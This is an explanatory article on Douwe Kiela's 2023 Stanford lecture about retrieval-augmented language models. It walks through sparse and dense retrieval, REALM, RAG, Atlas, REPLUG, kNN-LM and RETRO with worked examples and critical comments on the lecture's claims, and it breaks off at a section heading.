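# Douwe Kiela's Stanford lecture on retrieval-augmented language models

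## The lecture and the basic system it starts from

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building question-answering and writing systems in which software fetches relevant text from an outside collection and gives it to a language model before or while the model answers. A team at Facebook AI Research introduced the name in 2020, and companies now commonly use the method to connect a language model to their own documents. A RAG system has two main parts. The retriever scores stored texts against a query and returns the best matches, and the generator, a language model, uses them to write the answer.

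On 5 December 2023 Douwe Kiela, a co-author of the 2020 paper, surveyed the field in a Stanford University lecture titled "Retrieval Augmented Language Models". It was the last session Stanford listed for that autumn's CS25, a seminar on transformers, the neural-network design behind most current language models. The recording lasts an hour and 19 minutes, according to Class Central's course listing, *Retrieval Augmented Language Models*. People often date the lecture to 2024 because the recording went online on 25 January 2024, the date given in Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2024). Kiela also gave a different Stanford talk three days before the video appeared, *(Retrieval & Vision) Augmented Language Models* (Kiela, 2024), which adds to the confusion.

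The transcript of the Stanford lecture that circulates online came from speech-recognition software and gets some names wrong. "FACE" is FAISS, a search library; "ORCA" is ORQA, an early question-answering system; "Contextual BI" is Contextual AI, Kiela's company; and "ClickBase" is Hugging Face, where he ran research.

### The speaker and his interest

Kiela took his doctorate at Cambridge and then worked at Facebook AI Research, where he helped to create RAG. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) cites the RAG paper with Patrick Lewis as the first of its twelve authors and Kiela as the last. He later headed research at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and in 2023 co-founded Contextual AI, which sells retrieval-based systems to businesses. When he gave the lecture, he was chief executive of Contextual AI and an adjunct professor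 at Stanford.

Kiela was therefore selling the kind of technology he was describing, and he acknowledged this. Near the end he told the audience that retrieval was the easiest way he could think of to make language models cheap enough to earn money, then added that he was "very biased", and a moment later invited them to come and work for him. His bias matters little for his account of how search works, which is textbook material, but it matters more for his main argument, because Contextual AI was also pitching the idea that the usual RAG system should be replaced by one whose parts train together.

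Kiela has since moved to Google DeepMind, which agreed in May 2026 to hire more than 20 of Contextual AI's researchers, including him, and to license the startup's technology. The price is uncertain. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) put it at roughly $100 million and Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* (2026) at $80–90 million, both relying on unnamed sources.

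### Reception

Many people have watched the lecture, but it is harder to establish what they thought of it. As of June 2026, Stanford still listed it among nine selected recordings from the course, alongside talks by Geoffrey Hinton and Andrej Karpathy. A mirror page, clip.africa's *stanford cs25*, showed 151,000 plays about six months after release, though this is a second-hand figure and no substitute for YouTube's own count. By comparison, Stanford (2024) reported more than 500,000 views for Karpathy's CS25 lecture. Play counts measure only attention, and they probably include people who stopped watching after five minutes.

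Use of the lecture in teaching seems inconsistent. The GitHub reading list *awesome rag* includes it, but the list is fairly small, with 405 stars according to Context Awesome's *awesome-rag*. A course at the Chinese University of Hong Kong assigns other CS25 talks, but for RAG it points students to a survey paper and a talk by the researcher Akari Asai. Zettlemoyer's *Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2026), for a 2026 course at the University of Washington, adapts slides from a 2023 conference tutorial by Asai and others.

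Few written assessments of the lecture exist, and fewer criticize Kiela's argument in detail. Its Class Central page had no user reviews in November 2024. A long set of Chinese notes, *Retrieval Augmented Language Models* (2026), is an unreliable guide to what Kiela said. It attributes to him advice on "temperature annealing" and "gate dropout" and a remark about the cerebellum, none of which appears in the transcript.

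### What a language model lacks

A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product of such predictions:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating. Kiela stressed that OpenAI did not invent this; the oldest neural version he could find dates from 1991. He credited ChatGPT with fixing the user interface. Earlier models had needed oddly worded prompts, but further training on instructions and human feedback let people ask for what they wanted.

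Such a model has only its trained weights to draw on. Its knowledge sits "implicitly in billions of parameters", as Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, put it in a conference tutorial. In the Stanford lecture Kiela named five shortcomings that kept businesses with strict accuracy requirements from relying on language models:

- Hallucination. Models make things up, often with great confidence. (Kiela later narrowed the word to output that does not match the source taken as ground truth.)
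- Missing attribution. Nobody can tell why a model gave the answer it gave.
- Staleness. Training stops at some date, and the world carries on.
- Difficulty of revision. A European organization may have to remove someone's personal data under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and researchers did not really know how to take a fact out of trained weights.
- Difficulty of customization. Each company wants a model that works on its own data. Stanford course slides on the same subject add that a general model lacks access to private files.

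Kiela explained the remedy by comparing two kinds of exam. A plain language model is like a student in a closed-book exam, who must memorize everything beforehand, because all its knowledge is parametric, meaning stored in its weights. RAG makes the exam open-book by letting the model look things up in an index, a searchable store of texts outside the model. These terms have become standard, and Stanford (2025) uses "closed book" and "open book" to divide up question answering in its main course on language processing.

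An outside index makes it simple to keep the system current, revise it and customize it. The owner can add today's documents, correct or delete an entry, or swap in a different collection without retraining the model. But if the generator learned a fact during its own training, deleting that fact from the index doesn't remove it from the weights, so a firm that does this in response to a GDPR request may have only partly complied.

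Attribution and hallucination are harder, because they depend on what the generator does with the text it receives. A system can always show which passages it retrieved, and a reader can check the answer against them. But this shows only that the passages were in the prompt, and the model may still have answered from memory. When a listener asked about hallucination, Kiela conceded that a model like GPT-4 could ignore everything the retriever found. Asked earlier for evidence that retrieval helps, he cited a 2021 paper of his own on conversation, which found that retrieval reduces hallucination. It seems unlikely to eliminate it, since a model can still guess when it has the relevant passages.

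### Frozen RAG, step by step

People usually use "RAG" to mean what Kiela calls frozen RAG, which joins a ready-made retriever to a ready-made generator without training either to work with the other. A hospital, for example, might use it to let staff ask questions about several thousand pages of procedures.

1. A program cuts the documents into passages, perhaps a few hundred words each.
2. A neural network, the document encoder, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers representing its content.
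3. The hospital stores the vectors in an index, each with its original text.
4. A nurse types a question. A query encoder turns the question into a vector of the same kind, and the index returns the passages whose vectors match it best.
5. Software pastes those passages into the prompt, next to the question.
6. The generator reads the prompt and writes an answer.

The system cuts up, encodes and stores the documents in advance, and does so again whenever they change. For each question, it searches the stored pieces, pastes what it finds into the prompt and writes an answer.

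No part of this system is trained on the hospital's questions. Developers connect an encoder from near the top of a public leaderboard to a generator they may have access to only through a paid interface. Kiela pointed out that this setup works only because of in-context learning, the ability of language models to use information in the prompt without changes to their weights. As a machine-learning researcher, he found the setup inelegant, and most of the lecture is about whether training the parts together works better.

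Frozen RAG is cheap to build, and the owner can replace any part without changing the others. Its weakness is that a mistake in one step affects the steps after it. If the program splits a dosage table so that the drug's name is in one passage and the doses are in another, the search may return only the doses, leaving the generator with nothing that identifies the drug. The search step also has to be very selective. According to UC Berkeley (2026) course slides, a retriever typically picks between 1 and 100 documents out of more than a million.

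### Searching by counting words

The oldest method Kiela covered, and his starting point for everything in retrieval, is TF-IDF, which scores a document by the query words it contains. TF, the term frequency, is how often a word occurs in the document. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight; the idea comes from Karen Spärck Jones, whom Kiela called really underrated. In its simplest form the score of a document d for a query q is a sum over the words t of the query:

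score(q, d) = Σ tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t))

Here N is the number of documents in the collection and df(t) is the number that contain the word.

In a search of 1,000,000 documents for "the heparin dose", the word "heparin" has a weight of ln(1,000,000 / 10), about 11.5, if it occurs in 10 documents. The word "the" has a weight of ln(1) = 0 if it occurs in all of them. A page that mentions "heparin" twice therefore scores about 23 for that word, while every page scores 0 for "the", however often it occurs.

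BM25, the version most search engines settled on, makes two repairs. Under plain TF-IDF a page that repeats "heparin" ten times scores ten times as much as a page that says it once, which is silly, and long documents win merely by containing more words. BM25 replaces the raw count tf with

tf × (k + 1) / (tf + k × (1 − b + b × L))

where L is the document's length divided by the average length, and k and b are settings that an engineer can tune. With k at 1.2 and a document of average length, one occurrence counts as 1 and ten occurrences count as about 1.96. No amount of repetition gets past 2.2. The setting b controls how heavily the formula penalizes length.

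Kiela told the audience that the name BM25 stands for "Best Match 25" and that the 24 experiments before it had failed. That somewhat overstates the failure, since the BM25 formula reduces to BM11 when b is 1 and to BM15 when b is 0.

Engineers call this sparse retrieval. Each document is in effect a vector with one position for every word in the vocabulary, and nearly all the positions are zero because most words do not occur in the document. Ordinary processors compare such vectors very quickly. DrQA, Kiela's early example of a neural system with separate retrieval and reading parts, used sparse retrieval to answer questions from Wikipedia. Kiela thought it used BM25 but was not sure; its retriever actually used a form of TF-IDF.

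### Searching by meaning

Word counting fails when the query and the document use different words. A nurse who asks about "blood thinners" will miss a page that says only "anticoagulants". Dense retrieval tries to fix this with the encoders from the second and fourth steps above. They produce much shorter vectors, typically hundreds of numbers with few zeros, and are trained to produce similar vectors for texts with similar meanings.

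The usual score is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding the results. Real vectors are long, but this example uses two numbers each. A query at (2, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 against a passage at (1, 3) and 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 against a passage at (3, 0), so the retriever ranks the second passage higher. Some systems use cosine similarity, the measure in UC Irvine course slides, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. The scores are then about 0.71 and 0.89, which gives the same order.

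The encoders need their own training before the system can work. ORQA trains them without labelled data, by taking a sentence out of a passage and having the system find the passage it came from. DPR (Dense Passage Retriever) learns from questions already paired with matching passages. Kiela showed a graph on which a dense retriever beat BM25. Both training methods teach a retriever to find relevant text in general. In frozen RAG, the retriever gets no further training to suit the generator it is used with.

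Comparing a query with every stored vector becomes wasteful as the collection grows. With a million passages and 768 numbers per vector, one question takes 768 million multiplications. FAISS (Facebook AI Similarity Search), an open-source library from Kiela's former colleagues at Facebook, offers faster approximate methods. One of them, product quantization, cuts each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest of a small set of typical pieces. The computer can then store each piece as a single code number and look up its score in a small table. If 96 one-byte codes replace 768 four-byte numbers, a vector shrinks from 3,072 bytes to 96, but the search occasionally misses the true best match. Kiela described the popular vector databases as basically re-implementations of FAISS. That somewhat overstates its role, since several of them rely on graph-based search methods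 that came from elsewhere.

A single vector per passage also loses detail. ColBERT, from Stanford, keeps one vector for every word. For each query word, it finds the best match in the passage, then adds up those best scores, which takes more computation than a single dot product. The practitioners' notes *Beyond Naive RAG* likewise argue that the limits of basic similarity search are becoming clear, but that retrieval is still necessary. In late 2023, Kiela recommended DRAGON as a ready-made dense retriever. It is trained with progressively harder wrong answers.

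### Why combine the two

Kiela advised using both word counting and dense retrieval, because they fail on different queries. In his example, someone who searches for the brand Apple does not want documents about pears, but a dense retriever may well return them because the two words have similar meanings. The same error is more worrying in the hospital. Heparin and warfarin are both anticoagulants, so their vectors may lie close together, and a nurse who asks about one must not get the dose of the other. Word counting works well for queries like these that contain a specific name, though it does poorly on the one about blood thinners.

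Adding the two scores together does not work well, because BM25 scores and dot products run on different scales. One method Kiela mentioned, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each document's rank. A document receives 1 / (60 + its rank) from each list, where 60 is a customary constant, and the system adds the results. A document ranked third on both lists gets 2/63, about 0.032, which places it above a document ranked first on one list and twentieth on the other, which gets 1/61 + 1/80, about 0.029. In answer to a question, Kiela also suggested using BM25 to retrieve a large set of candidates and then dense search to narrow them down.

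SPLADE combines the two ideas in one vector. For each word in a text, a language model proposes other words that could take its place, and the system adds these to the word counts. "Blood thinner" can then match "anticoagulant", and the search is still as fast as one that only counts words.

Kiela's evidence for hybrid search was that developers were all using it, and he gave no figures for how much it helps. One listener questioned the Apple example, suggesting that a dense retriever should recognize the company from the context. Kiela agreed that it would if it were properly adapted to its context, but said that the retriever is very often frozen. Part of the case for hybrid search therefore depends on retrievers being frozen, and that part should weaken if joint training works as well as he hoped.

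## Training the retriever and the generator together: REALM, RAG and Atlas

Joint training adjusts the retriever and the generator together so that each suits the other. Training data normally consists of questions and correct answers, so it doesn't show which of several million passages would have helped. DPR learned from questions already paired with passages, but a hospital would have to pay experts to make such pairs for its own procedures. REALM, RAG and Atlas, the jointly trained systems that Kiela discussed at greatest length, learn from the answer instead. If reading a passage makes the correct answer more likely, training raises that passage's score.

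REALM and RAG both express this with one formula:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is the correct answer and z is a passage, and the sum runs over the passages. The retriever computes p(z | x), the probability of a passage given the question, by rescaling its dot-product scores so that they are all positive and add up to 1. The generator computes p(y | x, z), the probability of the correct answer given the question and that passage. The sum, called the marginal likelihood, is the system's overall probability of producing the correct answer, and training increases it.

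Suppose a nurse asks for a heparin dose and the retriever returns two passages. It gives a probability of 0.7 to a passage about storing heparin and 0.3 to one containing the dosage table. The generator gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 after reading about storage and 0.9 after reading the table. The total probability of the correct answer is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41.

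The dosage table supplies 0.27 of that 0.41, or about 66%, although the retriever gave it only 30% of the probability. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *REALM* that the gradient for each passage's score equals the difference between those two figures. Training therefore raises the table's score and lowers the storage passage's score, with gradients of about +0.36 and −0.36, without needing a label for the correct passage.

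In practice the sum covers only the few passages that the search returns, because running the generator on millions of them would take far too long. This causes a problem at the start of training because an untrained retriever returns irrelevant passages. The generator learns to ignore them, and the retriever then gets no useful signal. Guu and colleagues avoided this by first training the retriever on ORQA's task of matching a sentence to the passage it came from.

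### REALM and the cost of a moving index

REALM, by Guu and colleagues at Google, built retrieval into pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text. They hid words in a sentence, had the retriever search Wikipedia using the remaining words, and trained the system to predict the hidden ones. In their example, the hidden word comes before "at the top of the pyramid", and a passage about pyramidions helps the system predict it.

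The choice of hidden words matters a lot. A model can often guess a missing "of" from the grammar, which teaches the retriever nothing, so Guu and colleagues hid names and dates. On the development set of Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, the system's answer exactly matched a reference answer 38.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% when they hid words at random. They also barred the retriever from returning the passage the sentence came from, since it could otherwise have succeeded just by looking for identical strings.

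Updating the query encoder takes little compute, but any change to the document encoder puts every vector in the index out of date. REALM's index had just over 13 million passages. Kiela told the students that with a collection of trillions of tokens, a full update would be like re-encoding the internet after every batch of training examples.

Guu and colleagues made this practical by letting the index fall slightly behind. One set of processors trained the system while another re-encoded the passages with a recent copy of the encoder, producing a new index about every 500 steps, or roughly 400 times over 200,000 steps. Between rebuilds, the system used the old index only to pick candidates, then recalculated their scores with the current encoder. But when the researchers made the index 30 times staler, accuracy fell from 38.2% to 28.7%, below the 31.3% of their ORQA baseline.

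REALM scored 40.4% on the Natural Questions test set, compared with 33.3% for ORQA. A version of Google's T5 model that was 30 times larger than REALM but had no retrieval scored 34.5%. Most of REALM's gain over ORQA seems to have come from its better retriever. Adding REALM's retriever to the ORQA baseline raised the baseline's development score from 31.3% to 37.4%, while adding only REALM's reading model raised it to 35.3%.

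Kiela called REALM "visionary work", but it answers questions by extracting a span of words from a passage rather than generating text. It also updates the document encoder only during pre-training. For the later training on questions, Guu and colleagues built the index once and did not update it.

### RAG: one passage per answer or one per word

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) applied the same formula to a model that generates text in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined the DPR retriever to BART, a generator with 400 million parameters. For each training question, the system retrieved five or ten passages from an index of 21 million, each containing 100 words of Wikipedia text.

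They tried two ways of combining the passages. RAG-Sequence works out the probability of the whole answer from each passage and then takes the weighted sum. RAG-Token takes the weighted sum afresh for each token:

RAG-Sequence: p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × Π p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

RAG-Token: p(y | x) = Π Σ p(z | x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The sums run over passages and the products over the tokens of the answer. The difference matters when an answer needs two passages. Suppose the answer has two tokens and each passage has a probability of 0.5. The first passage gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09, because neither passage supports all of it. RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

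The results roughly fit this. On Natural Questions, where answers are short, RAG-Sequence scored 44.5% and RAG-Token 44.1%. RAG-Token did better at writing clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which often combine two facts. In a clue about Hemingway, it relied mainly on one passage when it began the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another when it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first word of each title, it relied less on any one passage, apparently because BART could already complete the titles on its own.

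Kiela told a listener that RAG-Token retrieves again at every token, but the RAG paper describes a method that takes less computation. The system searches once, using the original input, and RAG-Token draws on the same few passages for every token.

Lewis and colleagues trained RAG's generator and query encoder but kept the document encoder fixed. The passage vectors therefore stayed the same, so the researchers never had to rebuild the index. They reported that strong results did not require training the document encoder.

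### What Lewis and colleagues froze

Kiela said that the whole point of the RAG paper was that "this frozen thing doesn't really work all that well", and that nobody would have accepted the paper if it had contained only the frozen version. In a later interview, Madrona's *RAG Inventor Talks Agents, Grounded AI, and Enterprise Impact*, he said the paper's frozen baseline involved no training.

In the paper's experiment, Lewis and colleagues instead froze the retriever and still trained the generator. On the Natural Questions development set, RAG-Sequence scored 41.2% with a frozen retriever and 44.0% with a trained one, and RAG-Token scored 37.8% and 43.5%. On FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, the frozen retriever scored 72.9% and the trained one 74.5%, while plain BM25 beat both with 75.1%. Training the retriever gave useful gains, but the system clearly worked with a frozen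 one.

The frozen retriever also had an advantage because DPR had already been trained on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A hospital's ready-made retriever would not have been trained on the hospital's own questions, so keeping it frozen might hurt performance more.

So the paper doesn't test frozen RAG in Kiela's sense. Such a test would probably have gone badly in 2020, because frozen RAG depends on in-context learning, which, as Kiela told Madrona, only became a recognized idea with GPT-3. But a bad result would have reflected the limits of the generators available in 2020 and given very little evidence about later ones.

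### Atlas and the choice of training signal

*Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) provided the systematic comparison that earlier work lacked. The system pairs a dense retriever, Contriever, with versions of T5 that have up to 11 billion parameters. Its generator uses Fusion-in-Decoder, which encodes each passage separately and combines the results only when generating text. This makes it practical to read 20 passages instead of five.

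Atlas tested four signals for training the retriever. Attention distillation uses how much weight the generator places on each passage as it writes. EMDR² uses the marginal likelihood again, with the generator held fixed while the retriever learns. Kiela preferred the other two.

Perplexity distillation gives the generator one passage at a time and records the probability it assigns to the correct answer. It rescales those probabilities to add up to 1 and trains the retriever to match them. In the heparin example, the targets are 0.2 / 1.1 for the storage passage and 0.9 / 1.1 for the dosage table, or about 18% and 82%. Training on marginal likelihood would keep raising the table's probability until it was close to 1.

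The leave-one-out loss gives the generator all the passages except one and measures how much worse the answer gets. Kiela found this elegant because it captures the value of a single document. But if two passages contain the same dosage table, removing either one does little harm, so neither gets much credit. The method also takes more computation.

Izacard and colleagues pre-trained a 3-billion-parameter generator with each signal, then trained the systems further on 64 or 1,024 examples of each task. The scores below are averages over Natural Questions, FEVER and a conversation task called Wizard of Wikipedia.

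| Pre-training | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval at any stage | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| No joint pre-training | 30.0 | 34.9 |
| With retrieval, retriever fixed | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Attention distillation | 43.0 | 51.4 |
| EMDR² | 43.3 | 49.6 |
| Perplexity distillation | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 43.7 | 50.8 |

Kiela said that leave-one-out was "probably the best". It came first at predicting hidden words during pre-training and on Natural Questions with 1,024 examples. But perplexity distillation beat it by two points on the 64-example average, and on the 1,024-example average leave-one-out did slightly worse than a fixed retriever. Izacard and colleagues saw no significant systematic difference between the four signals. They chose perplexity distillation because it was more stable than attention distillation or EMDR² and needed less computation than leave-one-out.

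The more important result in the table is the gain from pre-training the generator with retrieved passages, which raised the 64-example average from 30.0 to 42.2. Kiela described this row as a sort of frozen baseline, but only the retriever was fixed. Training the retriever as well added between 0.8 and 3.5 points, and almost nothing with 1,024 examples. Izacard and colleagues concluded that pre-training mainly helps the language model learn to use retrieved passages. REALM's gains had come more from the retriever, perhaps because its retriever was weaker at the start.

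The choice of pre-training task mattered less. With 64 examples, the average score was 42.4 for filling in hidden words, 40.8 for writing a Wikipedia section from its title, and 40.1 for continuing a text. Kiela concluded that the task should match what the language model was originally trained to do, which for T5 is filling in hidden words. That is plausible, but a two-point difference with one family of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

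Izacard and colleagues also compared ways of updating the retriever during the final training on each task:

- Rebuilding the whole index regularly averaged 44.1 with 64 examples and 51.7 with 1,024. They estimated that rebuilding an index of 37 million passages every 1,000 steps adds about 30% to the computing cost.
- Re-ranking scored 44.7 and 51.6. The system fetches extra candidates from the old index, re-encodes only those with the current encoder and keeps the best, at an extra cost of roughly 10%.
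- Training only the query encoder, as in RAG, scored 45.7 and 51.0 and never requires a rebuild.
- Leaving the retriever fixed scored 41.1 and 48.3.

Adapting the retriever to the task therefore adds about three to four and a half points, and the method that needs the least computation gets most or all of the benefit. Kiela found this surprising, but cautioned that it works only if the document vectors are good to begin with. He expected the document encoder to need updating too for broader language modelling than these fact-heavy tasks.

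Atlas became known for its score on Natural Questions after only 64 training examples. With 11 billion parameters, it reached 42.4%, while Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 39.6%. In 2022 this was striking evidence that a small model with an index could beat a huge one at recalling facts. Atlas did not have this advantage on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. It scored 47.9% with five examples per subject, while DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 67.5% without retrieval.

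### REPLUG: adapting the retriever to a closed model

All of this assumes that the developer can change the generator's weights. *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) is designed for developers who can't. It gives the frozen generator one passage at a time and averages the resulting predictions, with more weight on passages that better match the input. Training the retriever requires only the probability that the generator assigns to the correct text. Kiela noted that most, but not all, language models make this probability available.

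Kiela described perplexity distillation as "basically exactly the Replug loss". The idea is the same, but the arithmetic differs. Atlas rescales the answer probabilities directly, while REPLUG first divides them by a temperature setting (0.1 in the paper) and then exponentiates. In the heparin example, this would change the targets from 18% and 82% to about 0.1% and 99.9%. The bigger difference is that Atlas also trains its generator, which REPLUG does not.

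In the REPLUG results, most of the benefit came from adding an off-the-shelf retriever, and training the retriever added less. On Natural Questions, Codex, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, scored 40.6% without retrieval, 44.7% with the off-the-shelf retriever and 45.5% with the trained one. On MMLU, the scores were 68.3%, 71.4% and 71.8%.

Shi and colleagues reported that Codex with REPLUG beat Atlas on Natural Questions, 45.5% to 42.4%. But they searched Wikipedia as of December 2018, which suits that benchmark particularly well. Atlas scored 45.1% when Izacard and colleagues gave it an index from the same date, which makes the two nearly level. Codex had seen only 16 examples to Atlas's 64, but it was also about 16 times larger. It seems fair to me to read this as a success for a frozen generator or for joint training at a much smaller size, though each reading is only partial.

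### Do systems trained end to end always win?

At the end of the lecture, Kiela predicted that optimizing a whole system end to end is "always going to win out". He cited the parser, a program that marks the grammatical structure of a sentence, as a precedent. Language systems once ran a parser first and passed its output to later stages, but developers dropped it when they found that one network trained directly on the final task did better. Kiela expected end-to-end training to prevail in retrieval too, and wanted to train even the program that cuts documents into passages.

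The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because people using a translation system didn't want the parse and lost nothing when it disappeared. A nurse does want to see the retrieved passage, and the hospital needs to edit the index separately. Joint training can preserve both, but retrieval then remains a distinct stage, unlike parsing. The general-purpose models that replaced the old pipelines also made frozen RAG possible, because they learned to use whatever text a developer puts in the prompt.

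Kiela's company, Contextual AI, tried to prove him right with models it announced in *Introducing RAG 2.0*. It had pre-trained, fine-tuned and aligned the models and their retriever as a single system. The company reported that they beat frozen systems built on GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral by a large margin, on tests that included Natural Questions, the trivia set TriviaQA and the financial question set FinanceBench. It said it had put significant effort into the frozen baselines, with careful chunking and hand-written prompts.

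This evidence is relevant, but it comes from the seller and does not isolate the effect of joint training. Contextual AI compared its own specialized models with other developers' general ones, so the gain could come from specialization, better components or joint training. Contextual AI later claimed to lead on individual components too, such as re-ranking, which makes the cause even harder to identify. A cleaner test would train a retriever and a generator separately on the customer's task, then compare them with the same pair trained jointly on the same data.

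Kiela's position was always less absolute than the slogan. In the lecture he said that developers could do "incredible things" with frozen RAG. He later told Madrona that training should always do better "theoretically", if the developer can access the parameters. The real question, he said, is whether specializing is worth the money. He still thought that cobbled-together systems made good demonstrations but scaled badly.

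The term "RAG" has come to mean the design Kiela wanted to replace. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines RAG as coupling a frozen language model with external knowledge. It credits the term to Lewis and colleagues, although their generator was not frozen. The definition shows that researchers now consider a frozen model the normal case, but not which design performs better.

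There are good practical reasons not to train the generator with the retriever. Many of the strongest models have closed weights, so their users cannot train them. Even when the weights are open, training can be expensive. Shi and colleagues cited a figure of 72 GPUs at $15,000 each to fine-tune the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, or more than $1 million in hardware. Tang and colleagues add that fine-tuning can damage the model's existing abilities.

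Models also go out of date quickly, and a jointly trained system needs at least some retraining for each new generator. The trained retriever may still work with a new generator, however. Shi and colleagues trained a retriever on signals from one GPT-3 model and then used it with eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. It cut the average number of bits needed to encode a text, a measure closely related to perplexity, by 7.7%, compared with 4.7% for the untrained retriever.

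The index can still be replaced after joint training. Lewis and colleagues tested RAG on 82 world leadership positions that changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It answered 70% correctly for 2016 with a 2016 index, and 68% correctly for 2018 after they swapped in a 2018 index without retraining.

Some of the training Kiela hoped for now happens in the parts around the frozen generator. Tang and colleagues describe one system that trains a model to rewrite questions before they reach a frozen retriever and reader. Another, AutoGraph-R1, uses reinforcement learning to build a graph of the documents, with the accuracy of the final answers as its training signal. This is close to Kiela's suggestion to train the step that cuts up documents, although the chunking methods Tang and colleagues describe still fix the passages before any question is asked.

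## Moving knowledge out of the model: RETRO and the small model with a large index

Joint training teaches a generator to use an index, but the facts it learned in pre-training stay in its weights. Near the end of the lecture, Kiela suggested going further and building "a language model that doesn't know anything". It would speak English and reason, and every fact would come from the retriever. He thought such a model could be tiny and need little compute to run, because a system computes the vectors in its index only once and then compares them with each query.

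kNN-LM and RETRO, the two systems he used to introduce the idea, go only part of the way. Both keep a normal language model, with whatever facts it has stored, and add a large index to it.

### kNN-LM: borrowing the next word from similar contexts

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added an index to a finished language model without retraining it. They ran the model over a text collection and, for every token, stored a vector for the text before it together with the token itself. To predict a token, the system turns the text so far into the same kind of vector, finds the nearest stored contexts (1,024 in their tests) and checks which tokens followed them. Closer contexts count for more. The system then mixes the two predictions:

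p(token) = λ × p_index(token) + (1 − λ) × p_model(token)

Suppose the text so far is "The antidote to heparin is". The model gives "protamine" a probability of 0.1, but most similar contexts in the index continue with that word, so the index gives it 0.8. With λ at 0.25, the best setting on the Wikipedia benchmark WikiText-103, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275.

The most important result for Kiela's idea came from a model trained on just 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Adding an index of about 3 billion tokens cut its perplexity from 19.59 to 13.73. The same kind of model trained on all 3 billion tokens reached only 15.17, so looking the text up worked better than training on it.

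Some of the gain from kNN-LM has little to do with retrieval, though. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the gain without any lookup, by combining two of the model's internal representations. Storing a vector for every token also takes a lot of space, about 15 terabytes uncompressed for 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

### RETRO, step by step

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer), a DeepMind system that made a much larger index practical by storing one vector for every 64 tokens.

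1. A program cuts the collection into chunks of 64 tokens. BERT, a ready-made network, turns each chunk into a vector. The index stores the vector with the chunk and the 64 tokens that came after it in the original document.
2. The program cuts the text that the model is reading or writing into chunks of the same length.
3. After each chunk, the system looks up its nearest neighbours in the index. It used two per chunk in training.
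4. A small extra network encodes the neighbours and their continuations.
5. The model draws on the encoded neighbours while it predicts the next chunk.

The last step uses chunked cross-attention. Attention lets a transformer give more weight to the relevant parts of a text, and cross-attention applies it to a second text, here the neighbours. In the chunked version, each chunk directly uses only the neighbours of the chunk before it. The first chunk therefore uses no neighbours, and the system never has to search with words it has not yet written.

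Kiela said that RETRO trained its query encoder, but Borgeaud and colleagues kept the whole retriever frozen. Because the vectors never changed, the team could look up every neighbour before training began. The index held 600 billion tokens in training and 1.75 trillion in testing, when it took up 93 terabytes. A search took about 10 milliseconds.

### Did RETRO beat a model 25 times larger?

Kiela said that RETRO "outperforms" a language model 25 times bigger "on the same data". The paper's abstract makes a weaker claim, that RETRO's performance on the Pile, a varied collection of text, is "comparable" to that of GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, with 25 times fewer parameters. The results partly support Kiela's wording. The 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO beat the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 on most of the Pile's test sets, but did worse on mathematics problems and chat logs.

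But other companies had trained GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 on their own data, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of retrieval. Borgeaud and colleagues also trained their own models without retrieval for comparison. On some datasets, adding retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times larger, which is the safer figure to quote. The benefit did not shrink as the models grew from 150 million to 7 billion parameters.

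Even that figure should be interpreted with care, because a huge index may contain parts of the test set. On WikiText-103, RETRO's perplexity was 18.97 with Wikipedia as the index and 3.92 with the full collection. Borgeaud and colleagues attributed part of the drop to overlap that their filters had missed. They found RETRO still helped on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the index, which they took as a sign that it does more than copy.

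Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. They rebuilt a small RETRO and measured retrieval's benefit token by token. Retrieval reduced the prediction loss by 11%, but almost all of that came from tokens that also appeared in the retrieved text, and the loss on the other tokens rose slightly. Their collection was only about 2.5% the size of DeepMind's, so a full-sized RETRO might behave differently. Copying works well for looking up a heparin dose, but it is much weaker evidence that a small model can reason about what it retrieves.

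### Kiela's doubts and NVIDIA's answer

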